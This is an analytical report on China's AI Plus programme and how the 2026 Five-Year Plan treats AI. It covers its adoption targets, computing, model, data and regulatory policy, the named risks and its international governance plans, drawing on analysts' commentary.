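AI Plus (人工智能+) first appeared in a government work report in March 2024. The name follows the pattern of Internet Plus (互联网+), a 2015 programme, and the plus sign means that AI can be combined with any industry. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China that compares three years of work reports, finds that the 2024 report mentioned AI innovation and the new programme only briefly. AI Plus appeared next to big data in a paragraph on the digital economy, as one task within digital policy.

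In 2025 Li kept the name and added detail. The report now mentioned large models (the systems behind chatbots), phones and computers with built-in AI, and embodied AI. These are mostly things that people buy and companies install, not research topics.

### Risk language from the Politburo

The Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen members, held a study session on AI in April 2025. Xi's remarks there are probably the source of the 2026 plan's language on risk. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that the plan's passage on safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response closely mirrors his remarks.

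The State Council used the same sequence in August 2025, when it called for systems of "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Chapter 14 of the 2026 plan changed the first step to "safety monitoring" (安全监测) and added risk management over an AI system's whole life cycle.

Unlike the 2021 clause on AI security, the new wording gives the state the job of monitoring AI systems in use and responding when they cause harm.

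### The AI Plus opinions of August 2025

The State Council turned the slogan into a programme with its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. In Chinese government usage, "opinions" (意见) are instructions from a higher body to lower ones. The State Council (2025) addressed these to every provincial government and ministry. It approved them on 31 July, according to *China Officially Released "AI+" Action Plan* by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. The document is dated 21 August, and the government released it on 26 August.

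The opening sentence sets the aim of integrating AI with all industries and areas of society to speed up "a new form of the intelligent economy and intelligent society" (智能经济和智能社会新形态), and six fields of action follow.

| Field | What the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for science and shared datasets; faster routes from discovery to product; joint work with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G; research on how AI affects human judgement and ethics |
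| Industry | Companies built around AI from the start; AI in design, testing, production and operation; intelligent farm machinery, drones and crop breeding; services that combine human and automated work |
| Consumption | AI assistants and companions; intelligent cars, phones, computers, robots, home devices and wearables |
| Livelihoods | AI in dangerous jobs and jobs with labour shortages; retraining; AI tutors; help with diagnosis and health insurance; care for children, old people and people with disabilities |
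| Governance | AI in city management, government services and public tenders; accident prevention, disaster warning, policing and national security; environmental monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology; help for developing countries with computing power, data and skills; the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance |

The State Council thus set AI tasks for factories, hospitals, schools and farms, as the running text of the 2021 plan had not.

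Eight supporting measures deal with what this wider use requires:

- **Models:** basic research, new architectures, more efficient training and inference (the running of a trained model), and ways to assess what models can do.
- **Data:** better datasets, ownership and copyright rules suited to AI, and payment for those who supply data.
- **Computing power:** AI chips and the software for them, very large computing clusters, and a national network that coordinates computing with electricity supply.
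- **Conditions for applications:** national test bases, technical standards, models and agents sold as services, and tolerance for failed trials.
- **Open source:** support for developer communities, with course credit for students who contribute and recognition for their teachers.
- **Talent:** AI education at every level, and shares or stock options to attract and keep skilled staff.
- **Policy and regulation:** long-term capital, public procurement, better evaluation of state investments, new laws and ethical codes.
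- **Security:** protection of models, data and infrastructure, and action against opaque models, algorithmic bias and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

The State Council made the NDRC responsible for coordination and left provinces and ministries to adapt the programme to their own conditions. It did not specify an amount of funding. Ministries have since written versions for single industries. The manufacturing version, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, provides for 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

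### What the 90 per cent target measures

The opinions set goals for three dates:

| Year | Use of new intelligent devices and agents | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Above 70 per cent | Broad and deep integration of AI in the six fields; rapid growth of the intelligent economy's core industries; a larger role for AI in public governance |
| 2030 | Above 90 per cent | An intelligent economy that is a major source of growth; wider access to the technology and its benefits |
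| 2035 | None | A completed transition to an intelligent economy and society |

In the Chinese government's original text, both percentages refer to 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率, roughly the "penetration rate for the use of new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and the like". Terminals are devices such as AI phones, intelligent cars and wearables. CSET's translation uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the Chinese term is the same for both years, so the 2030 target only raises the 2027 one.

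The Chinese can also be read slightly differently, because 应用 can mean "use" or "applications". SESEC chose "applications" and referred to the adoption of AI applications such as terminals and agents. In both readings, the target concerns how widely people or organisations adopt certain products.

The State Council didn't specify whether the target is 90 per cent of people, households, companies or devices. It also didn't explain what makes a terminal "new-generation", or how to combine phones and agents in one figure. If officials count phone owners and accept any phone with an AI assistant, much of the progress towards the target will come from people replacing old phones as they normally do. The target would be far more demanding if officials count companies that let agents run part of the business.

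The South China Morning Post's summary, AI in 90 per cent of the economy, is therefore too loose. It suggests a share of output or of industries, but the State Council set no target for either. Nine in ten people could carry an AI phone even if most building sites and small farms did not use AI. Part Four of the 2026 plan, which contains most of the AI policy, repeats neither percentage in its running text.

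### The Party Recommendations of October 2025

Two months after the opinions appeared, the Central Committee adopted its Recommendations for the 2026 plan. The Chinese text the government released contains 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) eight times, including six in item 14, on Digital China.

In item 14, the Central Committee backed AI Plus and used a stronger verb for it. Li had promised in 2024 to "carry out" (开展) the programme. The State Council wanted to implement it "deeply" (深入实施) and the Central Committee "fully" (全面实施), wording the planners then used in chapter 13. The Central Committee also expected AI to "empower" (赋能) "a thousand trades", an idiom for every line of work.

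The Central Committee also changed the State Council's list of fields. It named research, industry, culture, livelihoods and social governance, dropping consumption and global cooperation. Culture, which the State Council had covered under livelihoods, became a separate field.

Item 50 of the Central Committee's recommendations lists AI with data, biology, nuclear technology, space and the deep sea as areas in which China must strengthen national security, but the 2026 plan's part on national security does not mention AI. Chapter 41 of the plan names AI in discussing employment, where the Central Committee had referred only to the effect of "new technology" on jobs.

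### The "intelligent economy" and the final plan

On 5 March 2026, the day the draft plan went to the legislature, Li put AI Plus under a new heading in the work report, 打造智能经济新形态 ("create a new form of the intelligent economy"). In 2024 and 2025 it had come under headings on the digital economy. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) correctly describes the new heading as the first such proposal in a work report, but the State Council had already used almost the same phrase in the opening sentence of its opinions.

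Under the new heading, the Chinese government promised to spread intelligent terminals and agents faster, bring AI into large-scale commercial use in key industries, and support open-source communities. It also promised to improve AI governance. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds no mention of that subject in earlier work reports.

The change looks smaller in the rest of the evidence than in the heading. Li used 人工智能 seven times in the whole report, but not in the part that introduced the draft plan and its main tasks, where Li spoke of advanced manufacturing, technological self-reliance and Digital China. The planners also kept the older vocabulary. The running text of chapters 12 to 14 does not contain 智能经济 ("intelligent economy"), and one section is still about integrating the digital economy with the real economy.

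The plan's debt to the August opinions is easy to see in individual phrases.

| Subject | Opinions, August 2025 | Plan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effect | A revolutionary leap in productive forces and deep change in the relations of production (生产关系) | Deep change in the mode of production (生产方式) and a revolutionary leap in productive forces |
| Model research | Faster research on more efficient methods of training and inference | The same |
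| Government services | Create services that identify needs precisely, plan ahead and handle the whole process intelligently | Explore how to build such services |

The planners copied the phrase on model research unchanged but edited the other two. They replaced "relations of production", a Marxist term that covers who owns the means of production and who receives the proceeds, with "mode of production". The new term is broader, and in ordinary use it can simply mean how people make things, so the plan commits the government to less on ownership and distribution. For government services, they changed "create" to the weaker "explore".

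Some of the plan's wording on AI, such as the goal of exploring paths to artificial general intelligence, has no counterpart in the opinions. But the overlap is large enough that much of the increase in mentions reflects decisions from 2024 and 2025, made before the legislature added the existing programme to the national plan in March 2026.

### Reasons that officials give

Officials say they want AI to produce growth. The work report lists the intelligent economy under the task of developing new growth drivers, and the State Council wants it to become a "major growth pole" by 2030. State media repeated the argument when the opinions came out. In *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), an article on the Shanghai government's website, experts and executives predict that AI will upgrade traditional industries and support new ones.

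The Central Committee listed insufficient demand among China's problems, along with the difficult shift from old sources of growth to new ones. The planners added that supply was strong and demand weak. These statements do not attribute AI Plus to weak demand, and that explanation is flawed because AI in factories mainly raises supply, which could make the imbalance worse. The part of the opinions on consumption fits the explanation better, since new devices and services give households something to buy.

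*Promoting the Effective Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative* (2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, also links the programme to the rapid progress of large models and their spread into new uses. An NDRC official gave a more practical reason in an interview reproduced in gmt8press' *Opinions on Further Implementing the "Artificial Intelligence +" Action* (2025), saying that the measures responded to problems companies had raised.

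There is less evidence that an ageing workforce was a motive. The Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party wrote that "demographic shifts pose new problems for economic development", and the State Council wants AI agents in jobs that employers struggle to fill, but neither presented ageing as a reason for the programme. The same documents also show that officials worried about having too few jobs. Li's targets for 2026 included more than 12 million new urban jobs, and the work report promised employment measures that take account of AI. A shortage of workers may become a strong motive later, but it explains little of the wording from 2024 to 2026 beyond a few passages on care work and hard-to-fill jobs.

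### Causes that analysts infer

Analysts outside the government put more weight on events between the two plans. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo notes that drafters finished the 2021 plan before generative AI became the main field of technological competition. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, reached a mass public with ChatGPT in late 2022. AI Plus followed in March 2024, which fits this explanation. The vocabulary fits too, because hallucinations, agents and model inference are concerns of the generative period. But the ambition to use AI everywhere is older, and USSC's *Intelligent everything*, an analysis from a Sydney research centre, treats AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 AI plan. Generative AI therefore accounts better for the new prominence and detail than for that ambition.

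In the same forum, Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, emphasise American export controls on advanced chips, which began in 2022, as a cause of the change. Schaefer argues that the controls push China to get more out of the hardware it has, and cites the plan's national computing network, its tighter control over where data centres go and its support for cloud services. Chinese cloud use is about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States, so China could gain computing capacity by using the cloud more.

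This is good evidence on computing policy but weaker evidence on AI Plus as a whole, because a chip shortage isn't an obvious reason to put AI into schools and hospitals. Schaefer also gives a domestic cause for some of the same wording, which is that local governments built data centres without regard to demand or electricity supply. Officials are guarded about the chip controls. In the work report, Li named American tariffs as a cause of economic trouble in 2025, but on chips he claimed only new breakthroughs in domestic development. The planners wrote of "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控) hardware and software without naming the controls.

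DeepSeek, a Chinese company, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a capable model that anyone could download and adapt. Li had announced AI Plus ten months earlier, so R1 can't have prompted the programme. It may have prompted the emphasis on open source, which became a supporting measure in August 2025, though the 2021 plan had already encouraged companies to publish source code. In the 2026 work report, Li said that Chinese models lead the world's open-source ecosystem. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management, another contributor to the forum, thinks companies and the state support open source for different reasons. In Sun's account, a company short of computing power can sensibly give its model away and compete on efficiency, which also suits the state.

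Ben Murphy of CSET describes an older problem in China, where state universities and institutes make a larger share of scientific breakthroughs than in the United States, and companies often fail to turn them into products. Murphy is writing about technology policy in general, but the problem fits AI Plus, in which the State Council wants to move research into use faster and add test bases for applications. It would also explain why officials talk so much about applying AI even though they count its development among China's successes.

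## What the 2026 plan says AI needs: computing power, models, data and rules

AI Plus depends on inputs that a hospital or a machine-tool maker can't produce for itself. Chapter 12 of the 2026 plan covers these inputs in separate sections on computing power, models and data. Chapter 14 covers the rules, and the first entry in Box 8 adds research tasks on chips, software and safety.

Chapter 12 of the 2026 plan opens by describing computing power, models and data as the 底座 ("base") of "digital-intelligent" development. The plan thus applies the image of a foundation to the inputs AI needs, and they are meant to support digital development in general.

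### Where the computing power is to go

The section on computing power begins with data centres, which the government wants to build faster in clusters at national hubs. Other regions may add capacity "moderately" (适度) if conditions suit and local users need low latency, a short delay between a request and the answer. A data centre 2,000 kilometres away makes little difference to a company that trains a model for weeks, but software that controls a production line needs answers at once. The planners also want to divide work between distant clouds, smaller local sites and the devices themselves.

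Electricity is another reason to build far from the big cities. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for green power and computing capacity to be planned together. Chapter 7 continues "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), a project that sends data from the crowded eastern provinces to data centres in the west, where land, wind and sunlight are more plentiful. Chapter 47, on carbon emissions, adds that computing facilities should use energy more efficiently.

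The plan's wording on very large clusters is cautious. It uses the expression 论证建设, in which 论证 means examining the case for a project before anyone approves it. Box 8 uses the same expression for a research station on the Moon. The government has therefore committed only to studying whether to build such a cluster. Li Qiang was firmer in the work report of 5 March, which stressed the need to build huge clusters, according to the South China Morning Post article in The Star. The chips that train one large model exchange results constantly and need very fast links, so spare chips spread across ten cities are a poor substitute for the same number in one hall.

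For smaller jobs, the planners rely on a national computing network. Box 7 lists its parts as a platform to monitor and schedule capacity, and standards for pooling, connecting and running data centres. The term for connecting a data centre, 并网, is the one engineers use for connecting a power station to the grid. The idea is similar, in that a customer asks for capacity and the platform finds a data centre with room.

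Computing power is less interchangeable than electricity. Current from any power station will run any factory, but a program written for one company's chips may run badly on another's, or not at all. This is one practical reason for the standards. It is also a reason, besides security, for the plan's call for "self-reliant and controllable" hardware and software that work together.

### Who builds it and who pays

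The government expects companies to build and run data centres on market terms. It plans to support demand by buying computing services itself, and it encourages leasing and standard cloud services that customers can expand as needed. A small manufacturer could then rent computing power for a few hours instead of buying servers. The plan also aims to lower costs for small and medium-sized firms, but it gives no subsidy rate, price or number of firms.

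Public purchasing can also steer customers towards Chinese chips. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun cites a Ministry of Finance proposal to give domestic products a 20 per cent discount when officials compare bids. If price alone decided a tender, a Chinese supplier could charge almost 25 per cent more than a foreign one and still win, because a bid of 125 would count as 100. Sun also cites reports that subsidies have cut power costs by up to half for some data centres with Chinese AI processors. On this account, the state makes domestic chips the cheapest choice rather than ordering firms to use them. Sun asks what will happen if the technical bets behind the subsidies turn out to be wrong.

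Neither chapter 12 nor Box 7 sets a target for computing capacity, although Box 7 does have numbers for other infrastructure, including a million ports for a fast type of fibre-optic network. Kendra Schaefer writes in the forum that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets. The drafters may have left out a new national target because it could have started the race again.

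### Getting more out of existing chips

Schaefer sees the plan's computing policy as a response to American chip controls, and argues that the state can do little more to speed up high-end manufacturing at home because the remaining problems are engineering problems. Officials can reduce waste much more directly. The national network lets them send work to underused data centres, and Box 7 adds a promise to "actively develop public cloud services", which would move organisations off their own servers.

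The cloud policy may have the most room for improvement. Schaefer cites figures from CAICT, a state-backed Chinese think tank, that put cloud use at about 28 per cent in China and 60 per cent in the United States. Schaefer attributes the gap to state-owned enterprises and government agencies keeping their computing in-house. Their small data centres compete for a limited supply of AI chips and run them less efficiently than a large provider such as Alibaba Cloud or Huawei Cloud could.

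Sharing chips reduces the number needed because customers are busy at different times. If ten agencies each buy enough chips for their own busiest hour, many of those chips sit idle for the rest of the day. A cloud shared by all ten needs only enough chips for the hour when their combined demand is highest.

The figures suggest a large difference in cloud use between the two countries, but they don't show how much capacity China would gain. Schaefer doesn't define the cloud utilisation rate, which could be a share of organisations, of computing work or of something else. None of these would show how busy the chips in Chinese data centres are now, so the figures can't be converted into a number of chips saved.

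Other chapters support Schaefer's point about waste. The planners want infrastructure built only "moderately ahead" of demand (chapter 7) and warn against premature building and ineffective investment (chapter 16). Both passages are about infrastructure in general, which includes data centres.

The link to export controls is harder to establish. The 2021 plan, which predates the controls, already called for coordinated scheduling of computing power and for national hubs with clusters of data centres. However, the controls may well explain why the topic grew from one sentence to a whole section in the 2026 plan.

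The planners also want better chips. In chapter 8 they promise "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve breakthroughs in fields that include integrated circuits. Box 3 also lists more capable advanced manufacturing, high-performance processors and high-density memory. China can use computing power more efficiently while it waits for these efforts to succeed, and doing so would still save money if they did.

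Moving work to a few large clouds also concentrates risk, since one failure or break-in can affect many customers. Chapter 52, on economic security, provides for security assessments of cloud services and for backup systems. Mei Danowski, another contributor to the forum, notes that no earlier Five-Year Plan included disaster recovery and backup.

### Models and the AI entry in Box 8

The plan's section on models starts with basic theory and model architecture, meaning the way a model's parts fit together. It calls for faster research on more efficient training and inference, which would ease the chip shortage by letting the same chips do more work.

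The plan also calls for coordinated innovation across models, chips, cloud services and applications (模芯云用). Developers already have an incentive to do this. According to Sun, the Chinese company Zhipu AI adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the government had finalised the plan, because compatibility with domestic hardware had become a practical condition for large public contracts.

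Besides agents and embodied AI, the section encourages multimodal models and swarm intelligence (群体智能). Multimodal models work with several kinds of material, such as text, images and sound. Swarm intelligence comes from many units coordinating, as a group of drones can.

Elsewhere, embodied AI receives the most detail. Box 3 provides for training grounds where robots can practise, combined with training in simulation. It also includes work on robot bodies and components, and on models that join the "large brain" and "small brain" (大小脑). In Chinese robotics, "large brain" usually means perception and planning, and "small brain" means the control of movement.

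The plan calls for developing both general-purpose large models and models for single industries. The two compete for chips and engineers, but they also depend on each other, because a company can adapt a general model to its industry with much less data than it would need to build one from scratch. The government wants developers to improve both through use in "high-value" settings. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* takes the variety of approaches as a sign that Beijing is not relying only on making large models larger.

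The AI entry in Box 8 is shorter and closer to the laboratory. It has four tasks:

| Task in Box 8 | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Develop high-performance AI chips and a reliable set of basic software | Hardware, and the programs that let models run on it |
| Explore new basic architectures for models | Alternatives to present designs |
| Deepen research on algorithms that are "explainable" (可解释) and "capable of decisions" (可决策) | Systems whose reasons people can check, and systems that can choose a course of action |
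| Strengthen research on AI data governance and safety technology, and apply the results | Better control of data and protection against failure or attack |

The safety task continues the 2021 clause on "AI security technology" and uses the same ambiguous word, 安全. Work on explainable algorithms also has a safety use, since doctors who can see why a model suggested a diagnosis have a better chance of catching a mistake. But the entry doesn't divide the effort between making AI more capable and making it safer, and it includes no budget for either.

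### Two translations of 通用人工智能

The section on models includes the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for 通用人工智能". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes it as the most novel addition on AI, and the first use of the term in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. The term can mean "general AI" or "general-purpose AI", because 通用 can be translated either way.

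The usual English equivalent is "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. In the United States, people mostly use AGI for systems with human-like intelligence across a wide range of tasks, and the heads of leading AI companies predict when it will arrive. If the drafters meant this, the Chinese government has made such systems a national research aim and is, at least on paper, pursuing the same goal as the American companies. The lack of any passage on the particular dangers of such systems would then be a serious gap.

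Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose AI". This term refers to the range of things people can use a system for, without comparing the system to human intelligence. Read this way, the clause extends AI Plus by aiming for systems that can do many jobs in many industries. Researchers could work towards that gradually, without having to reach a set threshold before their work becomes useful.

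The surrounding text gives each translation some support. In the next sentence, the drafters contrast 通用大模型 with models for a particular industry, and there 通用 plainly means "general-purpose". But such models already exist, and the drafters ask for their further development in the same sentence. They would have little reason to explore paths to something China already had, so 通用人工智能 probably refers to something more capable. Chinese developers also use the term in this more ambitious sense. Costigan mentions that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has spoken publicly of wanting to create AGI.

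Costigan also writes that the clause is as close as the plan comes to mentioning AGI. But the brain science entry in Box 8 contains another possible reference, the task 构建类脑通用智能系统, "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The word 通用 is as ambiguous here as before, but "brain-inspired" is closer to the idea of human-like intelligence, and "build" is a stronger verb than "explore". A search for 人工智能 misses the task because the drafters left out 人工. Most of the entry concerns how the brain works and how to treat its diseases, so this one task is weak evidence of a national AGI programme.

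Under either translation, the government commits itself to little. The drafters set no date for the exploration, name no institution to lead it and attach no project to it. Costigan notes that AGI is missing from the work report and infers that officials see it as a longer-term goal. The omission proves little by itself, since Li had only a few sentences for AI, but it fits the plan's cautious wording.

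### Data for training

The plan's section on data first calls for a national inventory, or "one ledger" (一本账), so that officials know what data exist. Government departments are then to share more of their data with each other and open more of it to the public, or authorise companies to manage it. The plan also encourages companies to open their own data and calls for a lawful way to use personal data.

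The next step is to turn this material into training data. The planners call for AI corpora (人工智能语料库), which are large collections of text and other content, and for high-quality datasets in energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health and finance. The industry models depend on these datasets. Developers can collect ordinary prose from the internet, but a model that predicts power grid faults needs power companies' records, in a consistent format and with the errors removed.

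Under Chapter 10, the state will also open more of its scientific and engineering test data to companies. Ben Murphy of CSET thinks this makes sense but asks who will decide which companies get the data, and how much. The plan doesn't specify this, though the choice could give the selected companies a lasting advantage.

The most consequential phrase in the section may be 人工智能训练数据合理使用制度, "a system for the reasonable use of AI training data". Chinese lawyers use 合理使用 for cases in which someone may use a copyrighted work without permission or payment, similar to "fair use" in American law. If the drafters meant this, developers may get an exception that lets them train on books, pictures and articles without a licence. In ordinary Chinese, though, the phrase means only "reasonable use", which could also describe a system of licences and fees. The State Council's opinions of August 2025 don't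 settle which meaning was intended, because they mentioned both copyright rules suited to AI and payment for those who supply data.

Chapter 14 covers data ownership and trade. The government wants a single national register of data property rights and a national data market, with rules for setting prices and sharing income. It also keeps the "structural separation" of data rights, a 2022 policy that separates the rights to hold data, process it and sell products made from it. For example, a hospital could keep its records while a company earned money from a diagnostic tool that it had trained on them.

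The legislature's session made this passage slightly more urgent by adding "faster" (加快) to the draft's promise to improve the rules for circulating and trading data. Martin Chorzempa points out in the forum that a national data market is an old ambition in China. AI training gives it a new purpose, but companies with valuable data still often have good reasons to keep it to themselves.

### Which rules are new

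China already regulates AI more actively than most countries. The South China Morning Post article in The Star mentions rules on AI companions, data labelling and deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos). Since 2022, providers have had to file with the authorities through an algorithm registry before offering AI services to the public.

The verbs in chapters 12 and 14 help show whether the plan extends such rules or calls for new ones. Officials use "improve" (完善 or 健全) for existing rules and "establish" (建立) for new ones. "Explore" before a verb usually means they have not yet settled on a solution.

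| Subject | Verb in the 2026 plan | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filing of algorithms | Improve | Existing rule |
| Transparency and safety assessment | Improve | Existing rules |
| AI laws, usage standards and ethical guidelines | Improve | Existing, but no comprehensive AI law |
| Assessment of what models can do | Establish and improve | Partly new |
| Reasonable use of training data | Establish | New system |
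| Rights in AI-generated works | Explore and establish | New general rule |
| Rights and duties of developers, operators and users | Explore and establish | New general rule |
| Risk management over a system's whole life | Promote and establish | New system |
| Monitoring, warning and emergency response | Improve | Policy since 2025, new to a Five-Year Plan |

The last row shows the limits of this method, because a verb can make a new policy sound established. The plan calls for improving a system for monitoring and emergency response that officials had begun to describe only the year before.

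The two rules officials are to explore deal with disputes that AI makes common. If a designer produces a picture with an image model, the rights might belong to the designer, the company that runs the model or nobody. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, a court has to decide whether the developer, the operator or the user is at fault. The plan lists all three parties but includes no proposal for dividing responsibility among them.

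Risk management over the "whole life cycle" (全生命周期) could change more for companies. Filing and assessment take place before release, but a model may later behave differently because its developer updates it or customers find new uses for it. A life-cycle system would add duties after release and perhaps during training. Its effect depends largely on details that the plan lacks, such as which systems it would cover and who would inspect them. The plan does propose managing applications of technology by grade (分级管理), which suggests stricter rules for some uses than for others.

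Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points in the forum to a different style of regulation in chapter 5. Under "trigger-based regulation" (触发式监管), officials let a new industry grow and step in when concrete risks appear. In a regulatory "sandbox" (沙盒监管), they allow trials within set limits, as they have done with driverless taxis. Zhang argues that law in China often removes obstacles to a technology, and that the authorities have been permissive with generative AI too.

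Trigger-based regulation and life-cycle management are in tension. Officials who wait for a visible problem accept some harm in exchange for faster growth, while life-cycle management is meant to find problems before they do harm. The two can work together if monitoring detects problems early enough to trigger regulation before they do much damage. Otherwise, officials will have to rely mostly on emergency response.

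Legislators will probably keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they did in revising the Cybersecurity Law, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The newsletter reports that the NPC Standing Committee promised in March 2026 only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, almost the same wording as a year earlier. The NDRC's report to the same session went a little further, calling for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks.

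### The risks that the drafters name

Chapter 14 names very few dangers. The plan promises action against data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, all of which are wrongdoing by people or companies that the police or a regulator can punish. The chapter gives no example of a model failing while everyone uses it as intended. The State Council had been more specific in August 2025, when it listed opaque models, algorithmic bias and hallucinations.

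Outside chapter 14, the planners also treat AI's effect on employment as a risk. They don't mention AI-assisted cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI, though people at the same session did. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin and a delegate to the government's advisory conference, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. The industry minister, Li Lecheng (Li Yuecheng in the newsletter), told reporters that AI must remain under human control.

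*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* defends the general wording as sensible for a document that has to last five years. This argument has some merit, since a list from early 2021 would have left out most of what generative AI brought. The drawback is that ministries that have to prepare for emergencies learn from the plan that they need monitoring and a response, but not which emergencies to prioritize. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, made a more practical proposal in the People's Daily for an emergency mechanism shared by several departments, with regular drills.

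### International governance and the Global South

The final section of chapter 14 places AI within a wider programme of digital diplomacy. China wants to cooperate with other countries on e-commerce, digital payments and smart cities, and to take an active part in international rules on AI, digital currencies and data flows between countries. It also hopes for more agreement on data security, privacy and law enforcement across borders.

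The planners also want to explore "offshore computing facilities" (离岸算力设施). The plan doesn't specify whether these would be data centres in China that process foreign customers' data under separate rules, or Chinese-run data centres abroad. Facilities in China would sell Chinese computing capacity to foreigners, while facilities abroad could also give Chinese companies capacity outside the country.

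The government promises to promote an AI governance framework with broad participation by all countries and an open global AI "ecosystem" based on equal rights and mutual trust. Chapter 24 adds that China will put forward its own proposals for international AI rules. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds no significant shift here. The wording supports this finding, because China has long favoured broad forums, in which developing countries are a majority, over small groups of rich countries.

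The last item of Box 10 contains the most concrete plans. China wants to help set up a World AI Cooperation Organisation (世界人工智能合作组织), which The Star describes as a repeat of earlier commitments. It also plans an AI platform for Belt and Road countries and international centres for cooperation on applications. Governments would use such bodies to work out common regulatory frameworks, technical standards and ethical norms.

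It is unclear how the new organisation would relate to the United Nations. In August 2025, the State Council named the UN as the main channel for AI governance. The planners affirm the UN's central place in the international system in chapter 24, but they don't give it a role in the passages on AI. A separate organisation could move faster and give China more influence as its founder, but governments that distrust China could more easily stay out.

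One clause of the plan covers support for the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. China will help these countries with "capacity building" (能力建设) in AI, which in the State Council's opinions meant computing power, data and skills. Open-source models make such help cheap, because a university in Nairobi can download one without waiting for an aid project. Computing power is harder to provide, because China is short of advanced chips at home, and the plan gives no figure for how much it would provide abroad.

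## What the 2026 plan wants AI used for, and whether that makes it the foundation of the economy

Chapter 13 of the 2026 plan sets out uses for the computing power, models and data covered in chapter 12. Its title, 全方位推进数智技术赋能, means roughly "empower every field with digital-intelligent technology". The main text has one section each on the economy, daily life and government, and Box 10 lists the tasks of AI Plus.

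The chapter's running text and Box 10 divide up the fields differently. The text follows the Party's list of October 2025, which has culture as a field of its own. Box 10 follows the State Council's list of August 2025, which has consumption and global cooperation instead, and the box puts culture under livelihoods. The planners seem to have kept both lists.

### Factories, farms, services and laboratories

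The slogan for manufacturing is 智改数转网联, short for intelligent upgrading, digital transformation and network connection. A company that follows it fits its machines with sensors and control software, moves its records into digital systems, and links its workshops to each other and to suppliers. Most of this is ordinary industrial computing, but AI depends on it because a model can't predict when a machine will fail without records of how it runs.

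Box 10 mentions AI by name and covers every stage of a product's path through a company, from design and pilot testing to production and operation. Pilot testing (中试) is the stage between a working prototype and full production, where many inventions fail. The planners want national pilot bases for AI applications, where a steelmaker, for example, could presumably test a model under realistic conditions before relying on it. They also promise national "innovation highlands" (创新高地) for AI but don't name any cities.

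In energy, the box lists the control of power systems, exploration and extraction, and forecasts of wind and solar output. Grid operators must constantly match supply to demand, so a better forecast of tomorrow's wind lets them keep fewer power stations on standby. Under the plan, the share of non-fossil energy is to rise from 21.7 to 25 per cent by 2030, which would make such forecasts more valuable.

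The box has one sentence on farming, which covers breeding, production management and disease control and describes the planned upgrade as "digital-intelligent" rather than specifically AI. In services, the planners want devices and AI agents to spread through software, finance, business services, transport and logistics. A support network is to help smaller companies, but chapter 13 has no target for how many of them should adopt these technologies.

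The tasks for science could matter more than any of these in the long run. They include large models built for research, shared datasets, and work combining AI with fields such as quantum technology, life sciences and new materials. If AI helps chemists find a better battery material, every industry that uses batteries benefits, including companies that don't use AI. But the planners are tentative here. They want to "explore" an AI-driven way of doing research and don't specify which discoveries they hope for.

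The consumer tasks cover apps that save time or provide company, AI phones and computers, robots, and "experience centres" where shoppers can try these products.

### Schools, clinics and care homes

The plan's main text calls for using AI to help change how schools teach, and Box 10 lists AI study companions, AI teachers and lessons adapted to each pupil. The planners also want to explore using digital-intelligent technology to make education fairer, presumably by giving rural pupils some of what city schools offer. The same tools could widen the gap if good schools use them better, and the plan contains no indicator that would show whether the gap is narrowing or widening.

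In the running text on health, the planners write of "digital-intelligent technology" rather than AI, for use in assisted diagnosis, precision medicine, health management and insurance. They want its introduction to be "orderly" (有序), a word they don't use for schools. The box adds AI health assistants for residents and more assisted diagnosis in primary-level clinics. Those clinics are a sensible place to start because they have fewer specialists than city hospitals, though they may also have fewer people who can spot a wrong suggestion.

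Care for older people and people with disabilities appears in the same list as health, with little detail. Box 17 adds intelligent service systems, assistive devices and smart fire alarms for care homes with the means to use them. Chapter 40, on ageing, relies mostly on measures other than AI. The planners want to raise nursing beds from 68 to 73 per cent of all beds in care institutions, and they promise long-term care insurance and a more professional workforce. The chapter's "smart help for the elderly" campaign mainly aims to make common procedures and services simple enough for older people to use.

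### Government offices and public security

The planners want government offices to use large models, but "safely, prudently and in an orderly way" (安全稳妥有序). The caution is understandable, because people have good reason to believe a government chatbot and may lose money if it invents a pension rule. Much of the plan's section on this subject deals with an older problem, getting departments to share data so that citizens and local officials don't have to enter the same information repeatedly.

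The next use is 人工智能赋能安全治理, in which AI "empowers" the governance of safety and security, and it comes with no such caution. AI is meant to improve sensing and early warning, command decisions, precise management and immediate response. According to Box 10, this covers market regulation, workplace safety, disaster relief, public order, cyberspace and environmental protection. The planners also want to explore a system in which natural persons, "digital humans" (数字人) and intelligent robots work together.

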